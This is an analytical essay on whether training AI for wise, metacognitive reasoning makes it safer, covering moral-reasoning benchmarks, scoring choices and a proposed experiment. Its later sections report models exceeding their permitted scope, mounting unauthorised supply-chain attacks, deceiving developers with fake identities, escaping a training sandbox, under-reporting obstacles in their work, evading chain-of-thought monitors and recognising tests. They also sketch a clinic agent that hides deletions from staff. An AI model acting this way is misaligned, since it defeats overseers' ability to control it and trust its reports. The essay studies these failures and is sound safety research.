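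Another practical problem, which Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested whether 13 language models' choices in moral dilemmas matched the reasons they gave. The models' explanations clustered in the two highest stages of a scale of moral reasoning, far above the human baseline, but some models gave these explanations for choices associated with lower stages. Rewarding matched pairs might reduce such mismatches, but it might also teach a model to name whatever strategy goes with the answer the trainers want.

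A model can identify the recommendation in a piece of advice separately from the value behind it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) generated replies to everyday dilemmas, varying the recommendation and the value independently. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, identified the intended value in 68 of 72 replies and the intended recommendation in 71. These replies were written to differ, so answers from a model in training would probably be harder to classify. GPT-4.1-mini also reported only which value a reply appealed to, so anyone using it for training would still have to decide which values to reward.

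Training may not be enough on its own. Language models produce their answers one word or part of a word at a time, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that this design may limit how well they can reflect on their reasoning. They list some speculative changes:

- A system could pause and reconsider when its confidence fell below a threshold that developers had set using data on its past accuracy.
- It could keep a reliability score for each source and lower the score when the source's information led to mistakes.
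- Its answers could have to survive criticism from other AI systems. One example they cite is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises answers using written principles.

The record of past mistakes can largely determine what counts as a fault in the first two, but in the third, whoever writes the principles decides.

### Two advisers with the same score

To test the result, Johnson and colleagues would start from tasks that psychologists use with people. A participant reads about a social dilemma, or a choice between things that are hard to compare, and reflects on what to do next. Raters then score the reflection on criteria fixed in advance. Researchers would write new, detailed dilemmas for AI systems, because the published ones may have been in the systems' training data. Some of the new dilemmas would concern the systems' own conduct, such as whether to carry out an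 ethically debatable request. People or other models could do the scoring, provided that their scores converge.

Suppose researchers gave the clinic dilemma to two AI systems, one that reasons like the residents' adviser and one that reasons like the developer's. A rater scores each system from 0 to 2 on each of the six metacognitive strategies. The scores are invented.

| Item | Residents' system | Developer's system |
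|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 2 | 2 |
| Scenario flexibility | 1 | 2 |
| Context adaptability | 2 | 2 |
| Perspective seeking | 2 | 2 |
| Epistemic deference | 2 | 2 |
| Viewpoint balancing | 2 | 1 |
| Total for reasoning (out of 12) | 11 | 11 |
| Added item: seeks the residents' welfare | 2 | 0 |
| New total (out of 14) | 13 | 11 |

The residents' system loses a point because it doesn't foresee a lawsuit. The developer's system loses one because it treats the residents' interests mainly as obstacles. The two systems tie on the first six items, so training on that total would encourage both equally. The seventh item separates them because its author thinks the residents' welfare should count. An author who cared more about public spending could instead add an item on saving money, and if closing the clinic saved the most, the developer's system might score higher.

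The first six marks aren't fixed either. A rater who thinks balancing viewpoints means giving each interest some weight of its own could give the developer's system 0 for that item. The system would then lose with 10, even without an added item on welfare. A rater who thinks balancing only requires understanding the interests and planning for them could give it 2, and it would win with 12. The developer's system can therefore finish ahead, level or behind depending on how the rater interprets balancing viewpoints.

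The writer of the dilemma influences the scores before anyone marks an answer. If the text doesn't mention that some patients are too ill to travel, neither system can earn credit for noticing them. If it describes the developer at length and the patients in one sentence, a system may reasonably infer that the developer matters more.

Adding up the marks also involves a judgement. The developer's system scores 11 out of 14, or 79 per cent, because good marks elsewhere make up for its indifference to the residents. Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, proposes a summary score that prevents this by using a system's lowest result on any component. A system with 90 per cent on most components and 75 on one would score 75. If the researchers applied a similar rule to the seven clinic items, the developer's system would get 0.

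But a rater sees only what a system writes, so the developer's system could learn to add a paragraph about the residents' welfare without changing its plan. Piran's scoring rules partly address this by giving no credit for cautious words or lists of affected people unless they affect the decision. The developer's system could still pass, because its knowledge of the residents does affect its decision by helping it choose the smallest concession that will keep them quiet.

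### Scores on moral dilemmas

The tests closest to this plan measure moral reasoning, which overlaps with wise reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas, some in which a person asks an AI system for advice and others in which the system must act on its own. In one dilemma, a research system could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. A group of 53 experts, most with doctorates, wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma and weighted them from −3 to +3. The criteria cover whether the system identifies what is relevant, reasons clearly and logically, and reaches a helpful and harmless outcome.

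The researchers mainly scored the models' *thinking traces*, the text a model produces while working towards its reply. For closed models such as GPT-5, they often scored summaries of that text instead. The table shows the percentage of criteria that some leading 2025 models satisfied.

| Model | Identifies what is relevant | Reasons logically | Helpful outcome | Harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
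| GPT-5 (high) | 55.9 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 56.6 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
| Average of all 14 models | 52.7 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

The models did much better at avoiding harm than at weighing considerations against each other. But the scores partly reflect how much a model writes. In several model families, the smallest model scored highest overall, possibly because it wrote out more steps and so met more criteria. With scores corrected for length, the largest model came first in most of those families.

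Claude Opus 4.1's low mark on helpfulness shows how much scores depend on the rubric. The researchers found that the Claude models often gave a detached analysis and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale gives people credit for seeking a compromise, so the same habit could raise a score on that scale while lowering the mark for helpfulness.

*MoReBench* makes a serious attempt to be neutral between conclusions. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote a high-quality argument for one option and another group wrote one for the alternative. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = .56). This is good evidence that the rubrics don't strongly favour either option, but it doesn't show that they are neutral between moral outlooks, because moral philosophers wrote both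 the rubrics and the test arguments, and more than half of the rubric writers came from the United States.

The criteria on harmless outcomes penalise harmful or illegal advice. They make up only about 8 per cent of the total, but even a benchmark designed to assess process therefore contains some rules about outcomes.

In a smaller companion test, models had to reason within a given moral theory. They met more of the criteria for Kant's ethics of duty (65.9 per cent) and Bentham's utilitarianism (64.8 per cent) than for Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0 per cent). A model that handles some theories better than others might give users with different convictions unequal help, even if it tried to treat them all alike.

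*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) reports more favorable results. Nine families of models answered a questionnaire of dilemmas and averaged 90.4 out of 100 for practical wisdom, with GPT at 92.3, Gemini at 90.6 and Claude at 89.3. They averaged only 80.5 for justice and 76.9 for temperance. Aristotle would have found this profile strange, since he thought nobody could have practical wisdom without the moral virtues. The questionnaire scores wisdom as one of five separate virtues, so a model can score higher on wisdom than on justice.

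Other tests suggest that models have more trouble when a dilemma has no clear answer. *CLASH* (2025) asked models to judge high-stakes dilemmas from several people's perspectives, and the models struggled to recognise when someone would be ambivalent. Within the same family, models that reasoned explicitly before answering generally did better on clear-cut cases but worse on ambivalent ones, which interest wisdom researchers most.

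Humility is hard to score because models already sound humble. According to *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), the models stressed that reasonable people can disagree, apologised for their limitations and praised the question. Such language can make it hard to distinguish moral analysis from the polite style that models learn in training. The models also recognised famous dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley, and may have been repeating familiar summaries of them. This supports Johnson and colleagues' plan to write new dilemmas.

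### Who marks the answers

Ordinary people could be the judges. Scientific American reports a study in which 900 people recruited online favourably judged moral advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Their approval shows that the advice appealed to them, and a company may care about that. But the clinic's patients and its developer might approve of different advice.

Experts can provide a stricter standard, but a test based on their answers may reward sounding like an expert. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) scored answers partly by how closely their wording and meaning matched expert analyses. Four people without special training did much worse than the models on wording but about as well on meaning, so a measure based on wording alone would have ranked them far below models that made similar points.

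Models are the cheapest judges. *MoReBench* used GPT-oss-120b, which was also one of the models it tested. In its worst category, this judge scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with human experts. GPT-5 scored 77 but cost about 80 times as much.

A model judge follows instructions that someone else has written. In *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the instructions described the judge as an objective evaluator and assigned 20 per cent of the score to harmfulness, 15 to "wisdom depth", 15 to empathetic tone and 10 to acknowledging uncertainty. When marking wisdom, the judge had to look for answers that connect to broader human values. Applying these weights consistently wouldn't show that avoiding harm matters twice as much as admitting uncertainty.

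Johnson and colleagues would let models do the scoring if their scores converged. This is a sensible check on reliability, but judges can also converge because they share a preference. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* reports that people rated deliberation above intuition on reasoning tasks, even when they had information about how accurate the reasoner was. ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 gave ratings within about 0.6 points of the human averages on an 11-point scale. The models probably learned the preference from human writing. If human and model judges both favour answers that look carefully considered, their agreement could hide a shared mistake.

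Piran's proposal is more explicit about where the standard comes from. Before any model takes the test, a panel would decide which actions are acceptable in each scenario. The panel would have two specialists in the subject, two representatives of the people affected, and two ethical or institutional reviewers. A second team would look for flaws in the panel's decisions. Raters would then mark each answer from 0 to 4 on criteria such as how well it handles uncertainty and includes the people affected.

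Nobody has yet validated this test. Piran reports an exploratory study that used an earlier rubric. Nine evaluators, seven of them physicians, assessed how six chatbot set-ups handled five medical emergencies and similar cases. Awareness of long-term consequences received the lowest average rating, 2.70 out of 4. Piran warns that the results don't establish a ranking of the systems.

The most useful part of the proposal may be its treatment of disagreement. If reasonable assumptions lead to different verdicts, Piran would write a version of the standard for each and report the scores separately. These scores would not be a "culture-free ordering of wisdom". For the clinic, one version might give priority to the sick and another might count everyone's gains and losses equally, and readers could see how a system did on both. The panel would still have to decide whether a version that gave the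 residents' interests no weight was reasonable enough to include.

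## Whether wise reasoning makes AI safer or only more capable

A company could train a system to reason wisely, test it fairly and still not know whether it had become safer. Johnson and colleagues count a system as unsafe whether it does harm because it is incompetent or because its goals differ from those of the people it serves. Better metacognition should reduce harm from incompetence, but it may not correct bad goals, and a system with such goals could use the same skills to pursue them more successfully.

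Suppose the clinic stays open and assigns an AI system to remove duplicate patient records. The system can read files, delete them, and message staff.

### Fewer mistakes

Johnson and colleagues write that the main danger for now is that AI systems will fail the people who rely on them, for instance by giving incompetent tax advice. They expect metacognition to help because a system with accurate confidence could concentrate on the most likely risks. If it also knew its own weaknesses and monitored its work, it could anticipate failures and recognise dangerous moments.

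At the clinic, the system might be 99 per cent sure that most pairs of files belong to one person, but only 70 per cent sure about two files for a Maria Lopez. If its confidence is accurate, treating such pairs as one person's would be wrong nearly a third of the time, so it asks the receptionist. It accounts for its tendency to misread scanned handwriting by checking it twice. Before deleting anything permanently, it asks whether the clinic has a backup.

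Rules can also conflict. A privacy rule may require the clinic to delete old files, while the doctors want to keep them in case patients return. With the bias toward inaction that Johnson and colleagues suggest, the system would leave the files alone and ask the manager. Waiting does little harm here, but it would do more if the system had detected that two of a patient's medicines were dangerous together, so a safe system also has to judge when holding back is the greater risk.

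Other benefits would appear over many cases. A system that monitored its strategies could detect that it was treating similar files very differently. If it examined its training data, it might find that it had seen few Spanish names and was mistaking second surnames for errors.

This argument is strong within its limits, because it doesn't require the system to have unusually good values, only to be trying to do the job the clinic gave it.

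### Skills that serve any aim

Checking one's work helps with almost any task, and much of the research on AI metacognition aims at better performance. Johnson and colleagues review methods such as asking a model "could you be wrong?", which leads it to consider its possible errors, and adding a component that estimates the model's chance of success. Researchers have applied metacognitive methods to choosing tools, recognising sarcasm and surviving a simulated zombie apocalypse. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that not all of this research concerns wisdom. Still, the research suggests that developers would want metacognition even if they never thought about safety.

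Johnson and colleagues argue that wise AI would be more robust, explainable and cooperative as well as safer. Customers will pay for a system that copes with unfamiliar situations, can be understood and works well with their staff, so developers also have commercial reasons to pursue much of this and would probably do so anyway. Extra work on wise reasoning for safety's sake might then add little, or bring more capable systems sooner.

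This objection applies to some skills more than others. Developers have good reason to teach a system to catch its own errors, but less reason to teach it to stop and ask for permission, because customers buy *agents* (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers) to save trouble. Safety researchers could therefore make the most difference by working on the skills that slow a system down.

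Now suppose training has left the clinic's system with a bad aim, which is to eliminate duplicate files whatever the harm, even if patients lose their medical histories. If its metacognition were poor, it would delete files indiscriminately and staff would stop it within hours. Good metacognition would help it work out which deletions staff would notice, find the backups and plan for a manager who objects. Johnson and colleagues mention an extreme version of this worry, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parable of an AI that maximises paper clips and kills everyone while turning the Earth into them.

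### How the two kinds of harm add up

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a system could make fewer mistakes and still do more harm. Let an ordinary error cost 1, such as a lost record that staff have to reconstruct, and let a bad aim that succeeds cost 20. The average harm per task is then

harm = (error rate × 1) + (rate of bad aims × their chance of success × 20).

| System | Errors | Bad aims | Success of bad aims | Harm from errors | Harm from bad aims | Total |
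|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Better metacognition, same aims | 4% | 2% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Better metacognition, half as many bad aims | 4% | 1% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Better metacognition, same aims, stronger outside controls | 4% | 2% | 30% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Better metacognition cuts errors by more than half, but it makes bad aims succeed twice as often, so harm rises from 0.22 to 0.28. If better metacognition also halves the share of aims that are bad, harm falls to 0.16. Harm stays at 0.22 if that share falls by a quarter, from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

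The answer also depends on how bad the worst outcomes are. If the harm from a successful bad aim were less than 10, better metacognition would reduce harm even if aims stayed the same. Two people who agree completely about how a wise AI would behave can therefore disagree about whether to build it, because one worries mainly about faulty tax advice and the other about catastrophes.

In the last row, the developer keeps the success rate of bad aims at 30 per cent by restricting what the system can reach. This works as well as halving the bad aims, but only if the restrictions keep up with the system's skill. Otherwise, when the possible damage is large, the dispute depends on whether better metacognition makes bad aims rarer.

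### Whether better reasoning would bring better aims

The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If wisdom consists only of strategies for reasoning, people who accept the thesis have little reason to make an exception for it. The developer's adviser is a human example. A substantive definition avoids the objection, but the company would then have to give the system good aims some other way.

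However, the thesis is about which combinations of reasoning and aims are possible, while the calculation depends on which are common. Height and shoe size could in principle come in any combination, but tall people usually have big feet. Good reasoning and good aims might likewise tend to go together in AI systems, even if nothing guarantees it.

One reason to expect this is that some bad aims are misunderstandings. Johnson and colleagues regard specifying a goal as a typical intractable problem, because people leave so much to common sense. The manager who asked for no duplicates assumed that no patient would lose a medical history. A system that recognised it might have misunderstood her would ask what she meant. If the system could catch half of all bad aims this way, harm would fall to 0.16. If it could catch only a quarter, the improvement would leave harm unchanged. But the system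 will ask only if it is already trying to do what she meant. If it understands her wishes and pursues something else, asking her won't correct its aim.

Another possible reason is that language models learn from human writing, in which careful and humble reasoners are often decent people as well. Training a model to reason as they do might also teach it some of their decency. This effect would depend on how these models learn, and it might not occur in a system that learned mostly by trial and error.

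Johnson and colleagues also cite evidence that wise reasoners are more cooperative, but that evidence is modest even for humans. They acknowledge that AI wisdom might differ sharply from human wisdom, because human metacognition largely serves to save scarce mental effort and AI systems may have more computing power to spare. Shame and guilt also discourage humans from breaking promises even when nobody finds out, and an AI system may not share those emotions. A system that expects its developer to replace it soon would also have no long future of repeated dealings to protect by cooperating.

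Bad aims can come from users as well. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether people could use wise AI for malicious ends, and whether greater wisdom would reduce that problem or make it worse. Suppose a fraudster claims to be the clinic's auditor and asks the system for a list of elderly patients who live alone. A system that is good at reading context might notice that an auditor has no need for such a list. If he fooled it anyway, its skill at understanding people would help him choose his victims. Greater wisdom could therefore make the system less likely to accept bad requests but more effective at carrying out the ones it accepts, the same trade-off as in the table.

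Some people use "wisdom" to mean judgement that a person can't put into words. If a wise AI system couldn't explain why it had kept one file and deleted another, staff would have to trust it, and they would find it hard to tell good judgement from a hidden aim. Johnson and colleagues expect a wise system to be able to explain itself, because a system that monitors its own reasoning can report on it, though the report may be inaccurate.

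### Replies to the worry about wiser machines

Johnson and colleagues concede that trying to build wise AI would add risk if the alternative were to halt all AI progress. But they consider the attempt "clearly preferable" to the present course, in which capabilities advance quickly without wise metacognition. Their argument is convincing if metacognition mainly reduces errors. But if metacognition is one of the advancing capabilities, as in the second row of the table, adding it can leave people worse off than the present course would.

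Their second reply is that, in the medium term, AI will remain a tool that people use rather than an autonomous agent. But some systems already act with little supervision. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train without internet access but, on 20 September 2026, exploited a weakness in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but training continued for roughly another two and a half hours.

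Finally, they expect the benefits of wise AI to reinforce one another. For example, a system that explains itself is easier to correct, which makes it more robust. This is plausible if the system's explanations are honest, but recent tests give some reason to doubt that honesty improves with skill.

### Restraint in recent models

The most relevant recent tests measured whether models stay within limits, not perspectival metacognition itself, so they bear on the question only indirectly.

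OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the model in late September. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them ("model laziness"). It had also become worse at respecting users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and it described what it had done less reliably. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

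In GPT-6.1 Astra, persistence improved while restraint got worse. This is some evidence against the view that the two rise together, but it doesn't show that metacognition was the cause. An agent may stop early because it is lazy or because it is careful, and training that discourages stopping could remove both habits. A wise agent would distinguish an obstacle, such as a file that won't open, from a limit, such as a file it has no permission to open. The model may have failed to make this distinction, or made it and gone ahead anyway.

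Tests of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, provide some evidence that models knowingly exceed their permissions. The UK government's AI Security Institute placed it in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others use, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, arguing that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

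In those runs the model recognised the limit, as intellectual humility and attention to context would require, but crossed it anyway. It also created fake identities to deceive software developers, which takes some grasp of how other people see things. A defender of wise AI could reply that the model's excuses were poor reasoning. In some of the tests the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope, so the excuse that "nobody forbade it" was wrong, and with better metacognition the model might have noticed. But a system that didn't care about the limit wouldn't need an excuse, and better reasoning wouldn't give it a reason to stop.

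The rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent is also hard to interpret because the figures count only completed attacks. If both models had attempted an attack in 35 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded in 18 per cent of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 83 per cent, and the whole difference would be one of skill. The institute also ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and warned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

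OpenAI, by contrast, reports that across its own alignment tests the more capable GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra was more likely to stay within its authorised scope. These results are compatible with the institute's, since a model could behave better in most kinds of work and worse in cybersecurity. The institute's tests are more independent, while OpenAI's appear to cover a wider range of behaviour.

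On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). It also followed very difficult instructions 78.1 per cent of the time, up from 62.5 per cent for GPT-6, according to OpenAI figures in TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT’s GPT-6.2 to see if it could handle a change*. Following instructions helps an agent show restraint when the instructions set limits, but keeping a dinner plan within budget is weak evidence of what an agent will do when breaking a rule would help it finish a task.

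The new model's restraint did not improve as much as its skill. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. If skill grows while aims stay roughly the same, the change resembles the second row of the table. However, the browser test measured general hacking skill rather than how often bad aims succeed, and nobody has shown that metacognition produced the gain.

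OpenAI also found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its thinking traces. This finding bears more directly on metacognition, because evading such monitors requires a model to control what its written reasoning reveals. For GPT-6 Astra, most of the evidence of evasion came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows an ability and not an inclination. The ability still matters because a model can use it to report honestly or to hide something.

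OpenAI has responded largely with outside controls. It resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Infobae describes a central system called Control Room, which monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. OpenAI also tightened the models' limits on high-risk requests, which made them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. These measures, which correspond to the last row of the table, can reduce harm without settling whether better reasoning improves a model's aims.

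### An experiment that would decide the question

Comparisons between commercial models can't isolate the effect of metacognition, because a new model differs from the last one in many ways. Researchers would have to train three versions of a single model. The first, a control, would get extra training on ordinary tasks. The second would practise metacognitive strategies, such as judging its own accuracy and asking for missing data, on problems with no moral content, like forecasting rainfall. The third would do the same exercises and also learn to give weight to the people its actions affect.

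The second version might become more capable in general, which would confound the comparison. To correct for this, the researchers could train the control until it solved ordinary problems equally well. Johnson and colleagues note that existing methods can separate how well a system performs a task from how well it judges its own performance, although so far they suit only narrow laboratory tasks.

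Each version would then carry out thousands of simulated jobs in which crossing a limit would help. For instance, it might come across the manager's password while removing duplicate records. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already includes similar tests of whether the model respects warnings and declines to exploit honeypots (tempting opportunities that testers plant) while working on hard problems. The researchers would record errors, whether the system noticed the limit, whether it tried to cross it and whether it succeeded. They would need to separate attempts from successes, because only attempts reveal a change in aims.

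Bad aims may be rare, so the experiment would have to be large. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall from 2 per cent of runs to 1 per cent would take about 2,300 runs of each version, and detecting a fall to the break-even rate of 1.5 per cent would take about 11,000. The researchers could also measure how much metacognition helps a bad aim succeed by giving every version the same harmful goal inside a sealed simulation.

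The greatest difficulty is that a model may recognise the test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and a version with better metacognition might be especially good at it. That version could then stay within its limits during the experiment and cross them at a real clinic. As a partial check, the researchers could tell half the copies that they were in a test. If that version behaved much better when told, its good results would not be reliable evidence of its aims.

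If the second version tried to cross limits much less often than the control, whether or not it knew it was being tested, and did less harm overall, that would be good evidence that wise reasoning makes AI safer without added values. If it tried just as often and succeeded more, the skills would have made it more capable but not safer. If only the third version tried less often, the improvement would have come from its concern for the people affected, which a procedural definition of wisdom leaves out.
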